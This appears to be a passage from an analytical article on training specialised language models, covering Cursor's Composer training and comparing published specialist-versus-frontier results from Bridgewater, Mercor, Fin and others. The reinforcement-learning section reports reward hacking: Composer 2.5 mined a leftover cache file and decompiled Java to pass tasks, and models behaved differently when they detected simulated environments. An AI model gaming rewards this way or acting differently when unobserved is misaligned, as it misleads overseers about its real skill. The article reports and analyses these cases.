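L = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v | c_t) × log( p_T(v | c_t) / p_S(v | c_t) )

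Here c_t is the text before position t, v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the teacher gives three next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss at that position is 0.18. If training moves the student to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the loss falls to 0.02. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities that the second word was acceptable and the third less so, whereas a plain text example would show it only the word the teacher wrote.

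Companies that sell closed models rarely reveal full probabilities, and their terms often forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. This version of distillation is therefore mostly an option for companies whose teacher has open weights. The student also copies the teacher's mistakes, and because it trains on the teacher's text, it gets little practice recovering from its own. On-policy distillation gives it that practice by having the student write the text while the teacher supplies probabilities at each position.

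Cursor also used distillation to make Composer 2 faster. It added layers that predict several tokens ahead and trained them to reproduce the main model's probabilities. The main model then only has to check the predictions.

### Reinforcement learning

A rollout is one attempt at the whole task. For Composer, it is a simulated Cursor session, which might run to 50 turns of reading files, editing code and running commands.

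The method that Cursor used gives the model several tries at the same problem and compares them with one another. If answer i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = r_i - mean(r)

and the update moves the weights in the direction

g = (1/n) × Σ_i A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x)

where x is the problem, y_i is answer i, n is the number of answers and π is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The term ∇ log π(y_i | x) is the change in the weights that would make answer i more likely. Answers that beat the group's average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. If the model tries a problem four times and only the first answer is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the advantages are +0.75, -0.25, -0.25 and -0.25.

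GRPO, a popular version of this method, then divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Cursor left that step out, and a second group of four answers shows why. All four are correct, but one is a little wordy and loses 0.02 for it:

| Group | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct | The correct answer | 1.00 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
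| One correct | Each of the other three | 0.00 | -0.25 | -0.58 |
| All correct | The wordy answer | 0.98 | -0.015 | -1.73 |
| All correct | Each of the other three | 1.00 | +0.005 | +0.58 |

After the division, a slightly wordy answer in one group is penalized as strongly as a correct answer in the other is rewarded. Without the division, the difference between right and wrong counts 50 times as much as the difference in wordiness.

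If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Problems that are far too easy or far too hard therefore waste computing power. A model that solves a problem half the time will produce a mix of right and wrong answers in 87.5 percent of groups of four. If it solves the problem 95 percent of the time, only 18.5 percent of groups are mixed, though groups of 16 would raise that to 56 percent. Cursor ran into this when Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the team selected and created harder tasks as training went on.

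The training sessions need to resemble real ones. Cursor ran a copy of its live product's servers for training, so the model practised with the tools and harness customers use. Cassano says some tools are hard to describe fully in a prompt, and that training can teach a model the best way to use them. He has also seen models detect that they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there that they do not use in production.

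Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which served the model during Composer 2's reinforcement learning, says that "models love to cheat." In one feature-deletion task, Composer 2.5 found a leftover Python cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Both tricks can earn the reward without the skill the task was meant to teach. Cursor caught these cases with AI agents that monitor training, but a company without such tools could easily mistake cheating for progress.

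In very large models that use a mixture of experts, tiny rounding differences can also send a token through one block when the model produces an answer and through a different one when the training software processes that answer. The training update then changes a block that had no part in the answer. Cursor records which blocks each token used and makes the training software use the same ones.

### Learning from long sessions

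A single reward at the end of a long session is little help in identifying which of the model's hundreds of steps were useful. Cursor addresses this partly by training Composer 2 to summarise its own work. When the model fills its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, it writes a summary and continues from that. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code, so the model learns to write summaries that keep the information it needs. Cassano says the model has a window of 200,000 tokens but can work through millions.

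For Composer 2.5, the team also gave feedback at the point where the model went wrong. Suppose the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. It gets an error, recovers and finishes the job, so the mistake barely affects the final reward. The team inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates what the model's probabilities would have been with the hint. A distillation loss then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. This doesn't need a stronger model as teacher, because the same model does better with the right hint.

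Researchers have long disputed whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it choose its best existing answers more often. Cursor tracked both the average score and the best score out of several tries, and both rose during Composer 2's training. Rush takes this as a sign that the model was finding new solutions. But both scores could also rise if the model only became more reliable at solutions it already found occasionally. For example, if its chance of success on one try rises from 1 to 10 percent, its chance of at least one success in 16 tries rises from 15 to 81 percent.

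Cassano has a theory, though he admits he has no evidence for it. Pre-training exposes a model to mathematics written by both experts and struggling students, and he thinks early reinforcement learning mostly trains it to answer like the experts. He suggests this stage is quick and takes little computing power, while further gains take much more.

Once a model is good enough to release, Cursor keeps training it with what it calls real-time reinforcement learning. It looks for signs of whether users were happy with the results and ships an updated model every few hours. This works only for a model that people already want to use. Each request produces just one answer, so there are no others to compare it with, and bad answers reach customers.

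This further training can take more computing power than training the base model did. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter, reports that 85 percent of the computing power behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own training. If so, starting from an open-weight model mainly saved Cursor time. Cassano gives the same reason, saying that customers would have waited much longer for a useful model if Cursor had learned to pre-train first.

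### Speed and good habits

A model that gets only a reward for correct code may be slow, untidy or annoying to work with. Cursor therefore subtracts a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1-q) - 1) / (k(1 - q))

Each extra unit of effort adds a penalty of (1 + kx)^(-q), where x combines the tokens the model reads and writes, the number of times it uses a tool and the number of turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty per extra unit is 1 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = 3 and 0.1 at x = 99. This strongly encourages the model to finish easy tasks quickly but still lets it keep working on hard ones. The team found that the model also learned to save turns by using several tools at once.

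Other rewards cover coding style, communication and specific bad habits, such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. During training, the model at one point started writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team watched for new habits like these and sometimes added rewards to correct them, so people had to keep judging the model's work throughout.

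### Does specialising free up capacity?

Cassano compares a model to a storage drive because its weights can hold only so much information. Cursor cares about one job, so he thinks its model should use all that space for software engineering inside Cursor. He also attributes Composer's low price to specialisation, since a specialised model can be smaller. When asked whether the idea went against the bitter lesson, he replied that Cursor was scaling up too, but with data, and that taking in more data means clearing the weights of "distractions".

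Composer 2 is an awkward example of this because Cursor's training kept all of the trillion parameters in its base model, Kimi K2.5, so each token takes about as much computing power to produce as before. The low cost per token comes mostly from Kimi K2.5's mixture-of-experts design. Specialised training raised the CursorBench score from 36.0 to 61.3 at about the same cost per token. But this doesn't show that the model had run out of capacity, since much more practice could also explain the gain.

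Cursor took the opposite approach with its next model, Grok 4.5, trained with SpaceXAI and released in July 2026. It deliberately used a broader data mix, adding science, research papers and other office work, and called the result its most intelligent model. Grok 4.7, a later model in the series, has a new base that is larger than Grok 4.6's, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. If broad training leaves less capacity for coding, Cursor evidently thought a larger model could make up for the loss. These models also differ from Composer in size and computing power, so comparing them doesn't show whether training on code alone works better. A fair test would train two copies of the same base with the same computing power, one on code alone and the other on a broad mix, and Cursor has not published one.

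The storage argument is more convincing for small models. A 14-billion-parameter model has about a seventy-fifth as many parameters as Kimi K2.5, so it is far more likely to run short of storage capacity. Cursor evidently still sees a use for specialists, since it says it will keep releasing new models of Composer's size alongside the larger Grok ones.

### Which tasks a company can train for

Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the result without a person, because the company can then run as many attempts as it can afford. Code suits this well, since tests either pass or fail. For something like a summary, Dzhulgakov suggests using another language model as a judge, because judging work is easier than producing it. He would give the judge precise criteria and split a long list between several judges. A customer-service company can check whether a customer came back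 with the same question, but this is a weaker check because customers who give up don't come back either.

The task must also come up often. Cassano recommends that companies train their own models if they use a lot of tokens and have a product to optimise against. High volume gives a company varied problems and lets it see quickly whether a new version is better. Negotiating company mergers would be a poor candidate, because each firm handles few of them and may wait years to learn whether a deal was good.

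The task also has to stay stable long enough to justify the cost of training. A model that has learned one set of tools may need retraining when the product changes. Cursor's tasks have changed quickly. The median task in the third version of CursorBench is more than twice as large as in the first, and developers now hand over more data analysis and long-running commands. Cursor handles this by training often, but a company that can afford only one run a year needs a task that changes more slowly.

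Training can succeed on public data, such as code from GitHub, but rivals can train on the same data. The result is hard to copy when the training data is private. Cursor has records of how developers respond to its agent's work, and trillions of tokens of Cursor's data went into Grok 4.5. An insurer's past claims decisions could serve the same purpose, if someone has checked that they were right.

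## How strong is the evidence that specialised models match frontier models?

In 2026 several companies and one university team each trained a model for a particular task and tested it against frontier models. Most reported that their model won or came close. The margins are difficult to compare because some teams worked hard to get good answers out of the frontier models and others made little effort.

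### Labelling text

The widest margins come from tasks in which a model labels a piece of text. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) studied relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence with two marked names and chooses the relationship between them from a fixed list of labels. For a sentence stating that someone named Headley graduated from Northrop High School, the right label is "educatedAt".

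They fine-tuned five open-weight models, with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 examples from public datasets. Each run took up to 22 hours on a single consumer graphics card. They then tested the results against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the relations a model extracts that are correct, and recall is the share of the relations in the text that it finds. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, of 0.72.

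| Model | Parameters | Examples in the prompt | Average F1 on seven general datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, tuned | 3 billion | 2 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5, tuned | 0.5 billion | 2 | 0.828 |
| RoBERTa, tuned | 125 million | None | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.2, tuned | 3 billion | None | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | None | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Undisclosed | None | 0.662 |

The fairest comparison is between the models that saw no examples in the prompt. Llama 3.2 scored 0.821, against 0.693 and 0.662 for the two frontier models, and led both on all seven datasets. With about 53,000 test sentences, the lead is not due to chance. But the frontier models got only the list of allowed labels, with nothing to show how the people who built each dataset used them. GPT-5.4 ran at its default setting, without reasoning before it answered. An answer that wasn't worded as one of the allowed labels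 counted as an error. Christou and Tsoumakas say the result does not mean that small models are intrinsically stronger.

In CoNLL04, one of the seven datasets, the types of the two names (person, place, organisation and so on) completely determine which of the five relations applies, so a lookup table with no language model scores a perfect 1.000. The tuned Llama learned this mapping in training and scored 0.995, while GPT-5.4 had to guess it and scored 0.926. RoBERTa's result also suggests that the tuned models gained their advantage by learning the labelling rules. It is an older kind of model that sorts text into categories and can't hold a conversation, but it beat both frontier models once Christou and Tsoumakas had trained it on the labels.

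The margin also depends on where the labels came from. On a set of biographical sentences, the best tuned model scored 0.917 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.832. On a set drawn from novels, the scores were 0.749 and 0.324. Christou and Tsoumakas built the second set, using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to label the novels. For 2.3 percent of the relations, GPT-4o produced a label that was not on the official list. Counting those cases as "no relation" raises GPT-5.4 to 0.440 and the best tuned model to 0.757, which is still a wide gap. A model trained on GPT-4o's labels also learns its labelling patterns, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from understanding fiction better.

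The hedge fund Bridgewater gave frontier models a much better chance in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026). The paper covers six filtering tasks that Bridgewater's analysts do every day, such as deciding whether a news article matters to its investors. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged only about 50 percent accuracy when the prompt simply stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and reframed some tasks. For example, they split "relevant" articles into interesting and uninteresting ones, because news of a small share offering is financial but of little use to an investor who follows whole economies. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise it further.

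Bridgewater also trained the open-weight Qwen3-235B, mainly by reinforcement learning. It bought labels from non-experts, found that many were wrong, and sent its own experts only the cases where a model trained on those labels disagreed with the purchased label. On documents held back from training, the tuned model was right 84.7 percent of the time and the best frontier model 78.2 percent. Bridgewater's investors wanted at least 80 percent accuracy before they would trust a system in daily work, so only the tuned model met their threshold.

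Better instructions raised the frontier models' scores by about 25 points, roughly four times the tuned model's final lead. If Christou and Tsoumakas had put the same effort into their prompts and gained nearly as much, the tuned models' lead would have disappeared. The gain might have been smaller, since a label list already gives a model more information than a bare statement of the task. But a 13-point lead over a frontier model with a minimal prompt is weaker evidence than a 6.5-point lead over one whose prompt experts have refined.

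Bridgewater's tuned model matches the preferences of Bridgewater's own investors, and another fund might label the same articles differently. That would be a flaw in a general test of financial ability, but here the investors are the users, and a general provider can't learn their preferences unless Bridgewater supplies them.

### Small models with no extra training

Another much-cited kind of evidence compares small models with large ones and leaves specialisation out. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis*, gave five standard tests to 16 open-weight models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They did not train any of the models for the tests, and they included no closed frontier model. The smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models show the pattern:

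| Test | 0.5 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive or negative? | 92% | 89% |
| Primary-school science questions | 63% | 94% |
| Choosing the sensible end to a story | 39% | 68% |
| Questions about a passage, some with no answer | 30% | 80% |
| Grade-school maths problems | 38% | 81% |

The film reviews are a convincing case of saturation, because a 72-billion-parameter model does no better on them than the small one. The small model is far behind on the other four tests. On one of these, the maths problems, a different large model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached 92 percent.

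Cao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that small models come out ahead on every task. They base this on a "performance-efficiency ratio", which rescales accuracy, speed, memory use and delay to between 0 and 1, multiplies them and takes the fourth root. Three of these four measures favour small models. On the maths problems, the highest rating, 0.66, went to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got 58 percent right, while Llama 3.1 got 92 percent right and was rated 0.07. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen was the most accurate model on the passage questions but was rated zero, because it used the most memory, which gave it a memory score of 0, and the formula multiplies by that score. For a company that needs right answers, the accuracy columns are the relevant measure, not the ratio.

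### Office work

Mercor, which sells training data made by professionals, tested whether specialised training also helps with jobs that, unlike labelling, take many steps. Its paper *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) uses APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks from management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Each task takes place in a simulated company with dozens of documents and its own chat and email. Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning on 1,928 similar tasks written by experts. The share of benchmark tasks the model passed on the first attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent.

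A gain of 11 points is well outside the 1 to 3 points by which Mercor's scores vary from run to run. Mercor has a strong interest in the result because it owns the benchmark and sells the training tasks, but it also took steps to check it. None of the companies or prompts in the training set appear in the benchmark. When Mercor replaced the software around the model with a very different coding tool, most of the gain remained. Scores also rose on Terminal-Bench, an outside test of command-line work. Mercor released the trained weights and the records of the test runs, so anyone with enough hardware can rerun the tests.

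The comparison with frontier models is much weaker than the comparison with the untrained Qwen. Mercor also trained a 35-billion-parameter model and reported that it surpassed Claude Opus 4.5. By the time Mercor published in September 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5 percent on Mercor's current leaderboard. The scores may not be directly comparable, because Mercor planned to revise its test after the September experiment, but 27 percent is still far behind.

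Mercor had a better claim seven months earlier. In February 2026, a model that the company Applied Compute had trained on about 2,000 of Mercor's tasks, starting from the open-weight GLM-4.7, ranked first in corporate law on the benchmark and fourth overall. The specialised model therefore beat every general model Mercor had ranked by then in that one profession, but Mercor had both written the test and sold the training data.

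### Customer service

Fin's Apex 1.0 is the case that McCabe and Reid build their argument on. Fin gave VentureBeat figures for the resolution rate, the share of customers' issues that the software settles without a human agent:

| Model | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Fin Apex 1.0 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% |

Fin also reported that Apex answered in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the next fastest model, and hallucinated (stated something false or unsupported) 65 percent less often than Sonnet 4.6. Fin trained Apex on years of its own customer-service data and rewarded the model based on whether real conversations were resolved. It declined to name the open-weight model it started from.

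A two-point lead is small, but a trial could detect it. By the usual formula, that would take about 7,900 conversations per model, and Fin handles more than two million a week. It is unclear from the figures whether Fin ran such a trial or replayed old conversations, and outsiders cannot check because Apex works only inside Fin's product.

The two Claude models differ by 1.5 points, three quarters of Apex's lead over the better one, so Fin's choice of rented model could matter nearly as much as training its own. The comparison also left out Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was already selling when Fin announced Apex in March 2026. Opus 4.6 might have done no better, since Fin had found that newer Claude models did not improve its answers, but a comparison meant to show that Apex beats frontier models should include it.

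The resolution rate may also be misleading, because Fin charges customers per resolution and trained Apex to produce resolutions, so the test measured what the training had rewarded. If the count includes some people who gave up and left, a model could raise it without helping more people. The drop in hallucinations makes that less likely, because getting better at ending conversations would not by itself make a model more accurate.

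Apex 2.0 is weaker evidence than Apex 1.0 on how specialised models compare with frontier models, because Fin's product page does not compare it with any general model. The page lists 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions and 16.5 percent fewer hallucinations than its predecessor. Fin says the gain came from new training data and a stronger base model, but does not separate their effects. If much of the gain came from the base model, then general ability was still improving results and the task had not saturated.

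Fin does compare a third model, Apex for Procedures, with a general one. This model handles customer requests that take several steps under a business's rules. Fin reports that it had 15 percent more confirmed resolutions and 37 percent fewer hallucinations than Claude Sonnet 5, the best frontier model Fin tried. Fin doesn't name the other models it tried. It also doesn't give the underlying rates, so 15 percent more could mean a rise from 20 resolutions in a hundred to 23, or from 60 to 69. If an outside group confirmed the result, it would be the most interesting one in customer service, because a better general model should help most with these longer tasks.

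### Coding

Cursor has tested its Composer models against dozens of general ones on CursorBench. Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, argues that a test built from the company's own coding sessions separates models better than public benchmarks do. Cursor has made the benchmark harder several times in 2026, and Composer 2.5's position has changed with it. Each cell below gives the score and the average cost of a task at list prices:

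| Model and effort setting | Cursor's version 3.1, July | Cursor's version 3.2, late July | Cursor's version 4.0, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 72.9%, $18.02 | 70.5%, $17.32 | Not listed |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3%, $4.37 | 58.4%, $2.85 | Not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 5, max | 61.2%, $6.87 | 61.5%, $6.45 | 34.1%, $7.17 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2%, $0.55 | 56.1%, $0.44 | 27.7%, $0.68 |
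| Kimi K2.5 (Composer's base) | 31.9%, $0.87 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | Not listed | Not listed | 57.8%, $13.43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | Not listed | Not listed | 36.9%, $0.17 |

In July, Composer 2.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5 at an eighth of the cost. It scored nearly ten points below Fable 5, which cost 33 times as much as Composer. It also scored twice as high as its base model, Kimi K2.5. That is a very large gain for further training, even if the test favours models trained on similar tasks.

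By November, Composer 2.5 ranked 73rd of 81 entries (most models appear several times, at different effort settings). The new version of the benchmark added tasks that take many steps, and every older model's score dropped sharply. Sonnet 5 lost 27 points and Composer lost 28, so specialisation doesn't seem to have made Composer unusually vulnerable to the change. Its rank fell mainly because newer general models were much better at long tasks. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current Claude models, beat it by nine points at a quarter of the cost.

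Grok 4.7 did better than Composer, but Cursor built it for office work as well as code, which makes it closer to a general model than a specialist. On version 4.0 of Cursor's own benchmark, Cursor reports that Grok 4.7 scored 46.3 percent at extra high effort, 11.5 points behind Opus 5.5. It reports a score of 48.6 percent on version 4.1.

CursorBench scores also appear in sources that look independent. Epoch AI, for example, includes them in its benchmark collection but copies them from Cursor's leaderboard and does not run the tests itself.

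In May 2026, a specialised model came within four points of the best general models in a test that its maker did not control. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models for buyers, reports in *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) that Composer scored 62 on an index of three coding benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66 in Anthropic's own coding tool, and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in OpenAI's. Composer cost $0.07 per task in its standard version and $0.44 in its fast version, against $4.10 for Opus and $4.82 for GPT-5.5.

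Composer 2 had scored 48 on the same index, and nearly all of the later model's improvement from Cursor's extra training came from one of the three benchmarks. Its score on a hard selection from SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real codebases, rose from 12 to 47 percent. Its scores on the other two, which test command-line work and questions about code, rose by two and three points.

The Decoder's headline *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* was therefore fair in May. By July it would have been wrong to say that Composer 2.5 matched frontier models in general, because it did not match Fable 5, which was on sale by then.

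### How much to discount the results

The cases have different weaknesses:

| Case | How the testers prepared the frontier models | Was a stronger general model on sale? | Who made the test? | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christou and Tsoumakas | Label list, no examples | Yes, Claude Opus 4.6 | Other researchers, except for the set of novels, which is their own | Yes |
| Bridgewater | Expert instructions and automatic prompt improvement | Probably, GPT-5.5 | Bridgewater | No |
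| Mercor, 35-billion-parameter model | Same kind of agent software | Yes, Claude Opus 5 | Mercor | Yes |
| Fin Apex 1.0 | Not disclosed | Yes, Claude Opus 4.6 | Fin | No |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | Each provider's own coding tool | No | Artificial Analysis | Yes |

None of the testers fine-tuned a frontier model on the same examples, which would be the right way to test whether a small base model can match a large one. A buyer needs to know whether the specialised model beats what they could rent and set up themselves, and a comparison with a well-prompted frontier model is enough for that. Bridgewater's test made this comparison. The relation-extraction study covers only buyers who would do no more than paste a list of labels into the prompt.

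Some comparisons use an older frontier model, perhaps because building a specialised model takes months and the team chose the comparison at the start. These results can still be useful because they show how large a gap training closed. But a customer choosing a product in September can buy newer models, so Mercor's win over Opus 4.5 matters little commercially.

A test that resembles the training data is harder to judge, because a specialised model is partly meant to do well on familiar material. Bridgewater, for example, wants a model that sorts its own documents. But the results become less reliable when the test contains the training material itself. Christou and Tsoumakas found that about 23 percent of their biographical test sentences also appeared in the training set. When they removed the repeats and scored everything again, the best tuned model lost 1.4 points and GPT-5.4 lost 1.2,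 so the tuned model's lead hardly changed. Cursor's Grok 4.5 scored 66.7 percent on version 3.2 of CursorBench, level with Claude Opus 5 at high effort. However, its training data included Cursor's codebase, so the score is poor evidence that it had caught up.

Testing a model on an unrelated benchmark helps show whether training taught it a skill or only a test format. Mercor did this with Terminal-Bench, and Artificial Analysis in effect did it for Cursor. Fin has published nothing similar, although a suitable outside test is harder to find for its narrow task.

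Companies rarely announce failures, so some published leads may be luck. Suppose that ten companies each train a model exactly as good as the best general one, and that each measures the difference with a standard error of 1.5 points. On average, the largest measured lead will be about 2.3 points, and the company that finds it is the most likely to announce its result. A lead the size of Fin's could arise this way if the trial was small. With a standard error of 1.5 points, luck is very unlikely to produce Bridgewater's 6.5 points, and it can't explain the 13 points in relation extraction.

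Companies also choose which tasks to write about. Bridgewater says it sees the same pattern on many other internal tasks, but it has published results for six. Published failures tend to appear as details in reports of success. Of the 20 tuned versions that Christou and Tsoumakas tested on general text, five scored below GPT-5.4, and one of those scored zero because it wrote out its reasoning instead of the label. All five had no examples in their prompts. Fin's early attempts to fine-tune GPT-3.5 worked less well than better instructions, and they came up in an interview two or three years later. Nobody knows how many similar attempts went unreported.

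### Where specialised models hold up

The evidence is strongest for labelling tasks with a fixed set of answers and thousands of reliable examples. Christou and Tsoumakas gave frontier models the weakest prompts of any group, but their basic finding agrees with many years of earlier results. On TACRED, a standard relation-extraction test, their best small model scored 0.71, the same as SpanBERT, a specialised classifier that predates today's chatbots. Fin uses classifiers of this older type to read customers' feedback and to decide when to bring in a person, and it says the feedback model matches large language models at a fraction of the cost. A frontier model with good instructions might close much of the gap in accuracy, but it would have to be more accurate than the small model to justify using a much larger one.

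Bridgewater's result is the best evidence for tasks that depend on a particular organisation's judgement. Its main weakness is that Bridgewater chose the tasks, supplied the right answers and ran the test. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells the training service that Bridgewater used, also published the result. An outside replication would need another firm with its own experts, because the right answers differ from firm to firm.

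In coding, Composer 2.5 came close to the best general models on moderately long tasks in the spring and early summer of 2026, and an independent tester confirmed this. The model never led the overall ranking, and on the longer tasks that Cursor introduced in November, it lost to general models that cost less to run.

Fin's lead in customer service is plausible, but nobody outside the company has verified it, and it is small enough to depend on details that Fin hasn't published. An independent group could settle whether the lead is real in a week or two if Fin let it run Apex and the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models on the same few thousand live conversations, with instructions that each provider had helped to write.

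Published tests on long professional work support the claim that specialised training improves open-weight models, but not that it makes them match frontier models. The exceptions are Applied Compute's first place in corporate law in February 2026 and Fin's claim for Apex for Procedures. In both cases, a company with a commercial interest in the result designed the test.

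## How much of the result comes from the product around the model?

Apex, Fin's own answer model, added about two points to its resolution rate. In the previous three years, while Fin still rented its main model, the rate rose by nearly 40 points. Reid told Chain of Thought that the rate was about 30 percent at launch and heading towards 70, and that the vast majority of the gain came from the parts around the main language model. He described Fin as a cluster of 10 or 15 machine-learning problems, where his team gains a percentage point here and there.

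### One question, step by step

Fin now runs nine models of its own, and a typed question usually passes through seven of them. The last column of the table gives what Fin has reported from live customers.

| Step | Model now | What it replaced | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the language | XLM-RoBERTa | FastText, a simple open-source classifier | Settled on a language in 6 points more conversations |
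| Check for a question and summarise it | ModernBERT, then Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters | One GPT-4.1 prompt | Fin answered 0.6 points fewer conversations |
| Find 40 passages | Snowflake Arctic 2, further trained | Two general open-weight search models | Resolution rate rose, amount undisclosed |
| Put the passages in order | ModernBERT | Cohere's commercial Rerank v3.5 | Resolution rate rose, amount undisclosed |
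| Write the answer | Apex 2.0 | Apex 1.0, and Claude before it | 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 |
| Decide whether to bring in a person | ModernBERT, with a large model for about 10 percent of cases | A large model alone | Resolution rate rose, amount undisclosed |
| Read the customer's reaction | ModernBERT | A large model | About as accurate as the large model |

The language detector FastText classified the message "im need help" as German with 92 percent confidence, according to *Building a Better Language Detection Model for Fin* (Patel, 2025), a companion article to *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin*. Any large model could reply in the right language without a detector, but a business may not want to support every language. Patel gives the hypothetical example of a Swiss telecoms company whose staff speak English, German, French and Italian. If Fin replied to a customer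 in Dutch, nobody on the staff could take over the conversation. Fin therefore checks whether the detected language is on the business's list. If it isn't, Fin tries the language of the customer's browser, then falls back to the business's default.

The next model detects no question in "im need help", so Fin has nothing to search for yet. The customer adds "charged 2 times this month??", and the summariser turns the exchange into something like "Why was I charged twice this month?" Intercom, as the company was then called, used to detect and summarise questions with a single GPT-4.1 prompt, which had grown to more than 80 examples and 5,000 tokens of instructions. Much of it handled 17 kinds of message that contain no question, such as greetings, thanks and gibberish. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Qwen for the summary cut the cost of a whole transaction by 12.5 percent, which is consistent with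 Reid's recollection that it saved nearly all of the summariser's own cost.

The search model has already turned each passage of the business's help pages into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same to the summary and picks the 40 closest passages. Patel's team trained it on about two million real queries, using passages that had helped Fin answer and passages that had looked relevant but hadn't helped. After training, its success rate on English queries rose from 45 to 74 percent in a test where it had to rank every relevant passage above ten irrelevant ones. Voyage-Large-3, a bigger commercial model, scored 55 percent.

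The reranker is slower and more careful, because it reads the summary and a passage together. Yarullin (2025), in *How We Built a World-Class Reranker for Fin*, trained it on pairs of passages that a large language model had already put in order. If passage i should come above passage j, and the reranker scores them s_i and s_j, the loss for that pair is

log(1 + exp(s_j - s_i))

The loss is 0.31 when the better passage scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training pushes the two scores into the right order.

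Apex writes an answer from the passages at the top of the list. A router also reads the conversation and chooses whether to let Fin answer, offer to transfer the customer to a person, or transfer them immediately. If the business has written a rule such as "escalate immediately if the user expresses anger about billing", the router can transfer the customer with the double charge and cite the rule. Finally, Fin asks whether the answer helped, and another small model interprets the reply.

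### Where the forty points came from

Fin's rate was about 30 percent at its launch in March 2023. Intercom's *Meet Fin 2* gave an average of 51 percent for the second version, and the company later reported 67 percent across more than 7,000 customer teams. That is a rise of roughly one point a month over three years. The average covers a changing group of customers, and the company says the questions have become harder, so the underlying improvement may be larger than the figures suggest.

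It is much less clear how much each part contributed, because Fin withholds the sizes of its gains for competitive reasons. Yarullin tested the new reranker on 1.5 million live conversations and found a statistically significant improvement. With two equal groups and a resolution rate around 65 percent, a gain of 0.2 percentage points would be enough to reach significance. The published results therefore show that the reranker helped, but it might have added 0.2 points or several.

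A component's score also overstates its effect on the product. The reranker beat Cohere's by 17 percent on a standard ranking score, but when Yarullin replayed 1,500 conversations through the whole system, the share of useful passages that reached the answer model rose only from 67.7 to 69.8 percent.

Most of the rise in Fin's resolution rate probably came before these custom models, from better prompts, ready-made search models and better rented language models. Fin described most of the custom models in September 2025, and its account of the summariser put the average rate above 60 percent by then. Reid says his team spent much of 2023 and early 2024 working out what text to give the main model. That supports his view that the surrounding system mattered, but it is weaker evidence for training specialised models to run it.

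There is also no single correct way to divide the credit, because each part's share depends on which improved first. Suppose, with invented figures, that Fin at launch found the right passage for 50 percent of questions and answered 60 percent of those satisfactorily, so it resolved 30 percent. Now suppose those rates have risen to 80 and 85 percent, so it resolves 68 percent. If the search had improved first, it would have added 18 points and the answer model 20. In the reverse order, the answer model would have added 12.5 points and the search 25.5. The search therefore accounts for 47 percent of the gain in the first case and 67 percent in the second.

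Reid's account of the early days shows how much the parts depend on each other. He says that models before GPT-4 did not reliably stick to the text they were given, and that some of Fin's competitors simply passed customers' questions to GPT-3.5. Good search would have been of limited use if the model's answers did not reflect the search results.

Some gains may have little to do with better answers. Reid's team found that slower replies almost always produce more resolutions, including ones that customers confirm, perhaps because customers think the software has worked harder. A system that escalates less often will also resolve more conversations by definition, unless the customers it keeps leave unhappy. Yarullin's *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* reports that confirmed resolutions also rose in the router's trial, which makes it less likely that the gain came only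 from escalating less often.

### Changing the system and keeping the model

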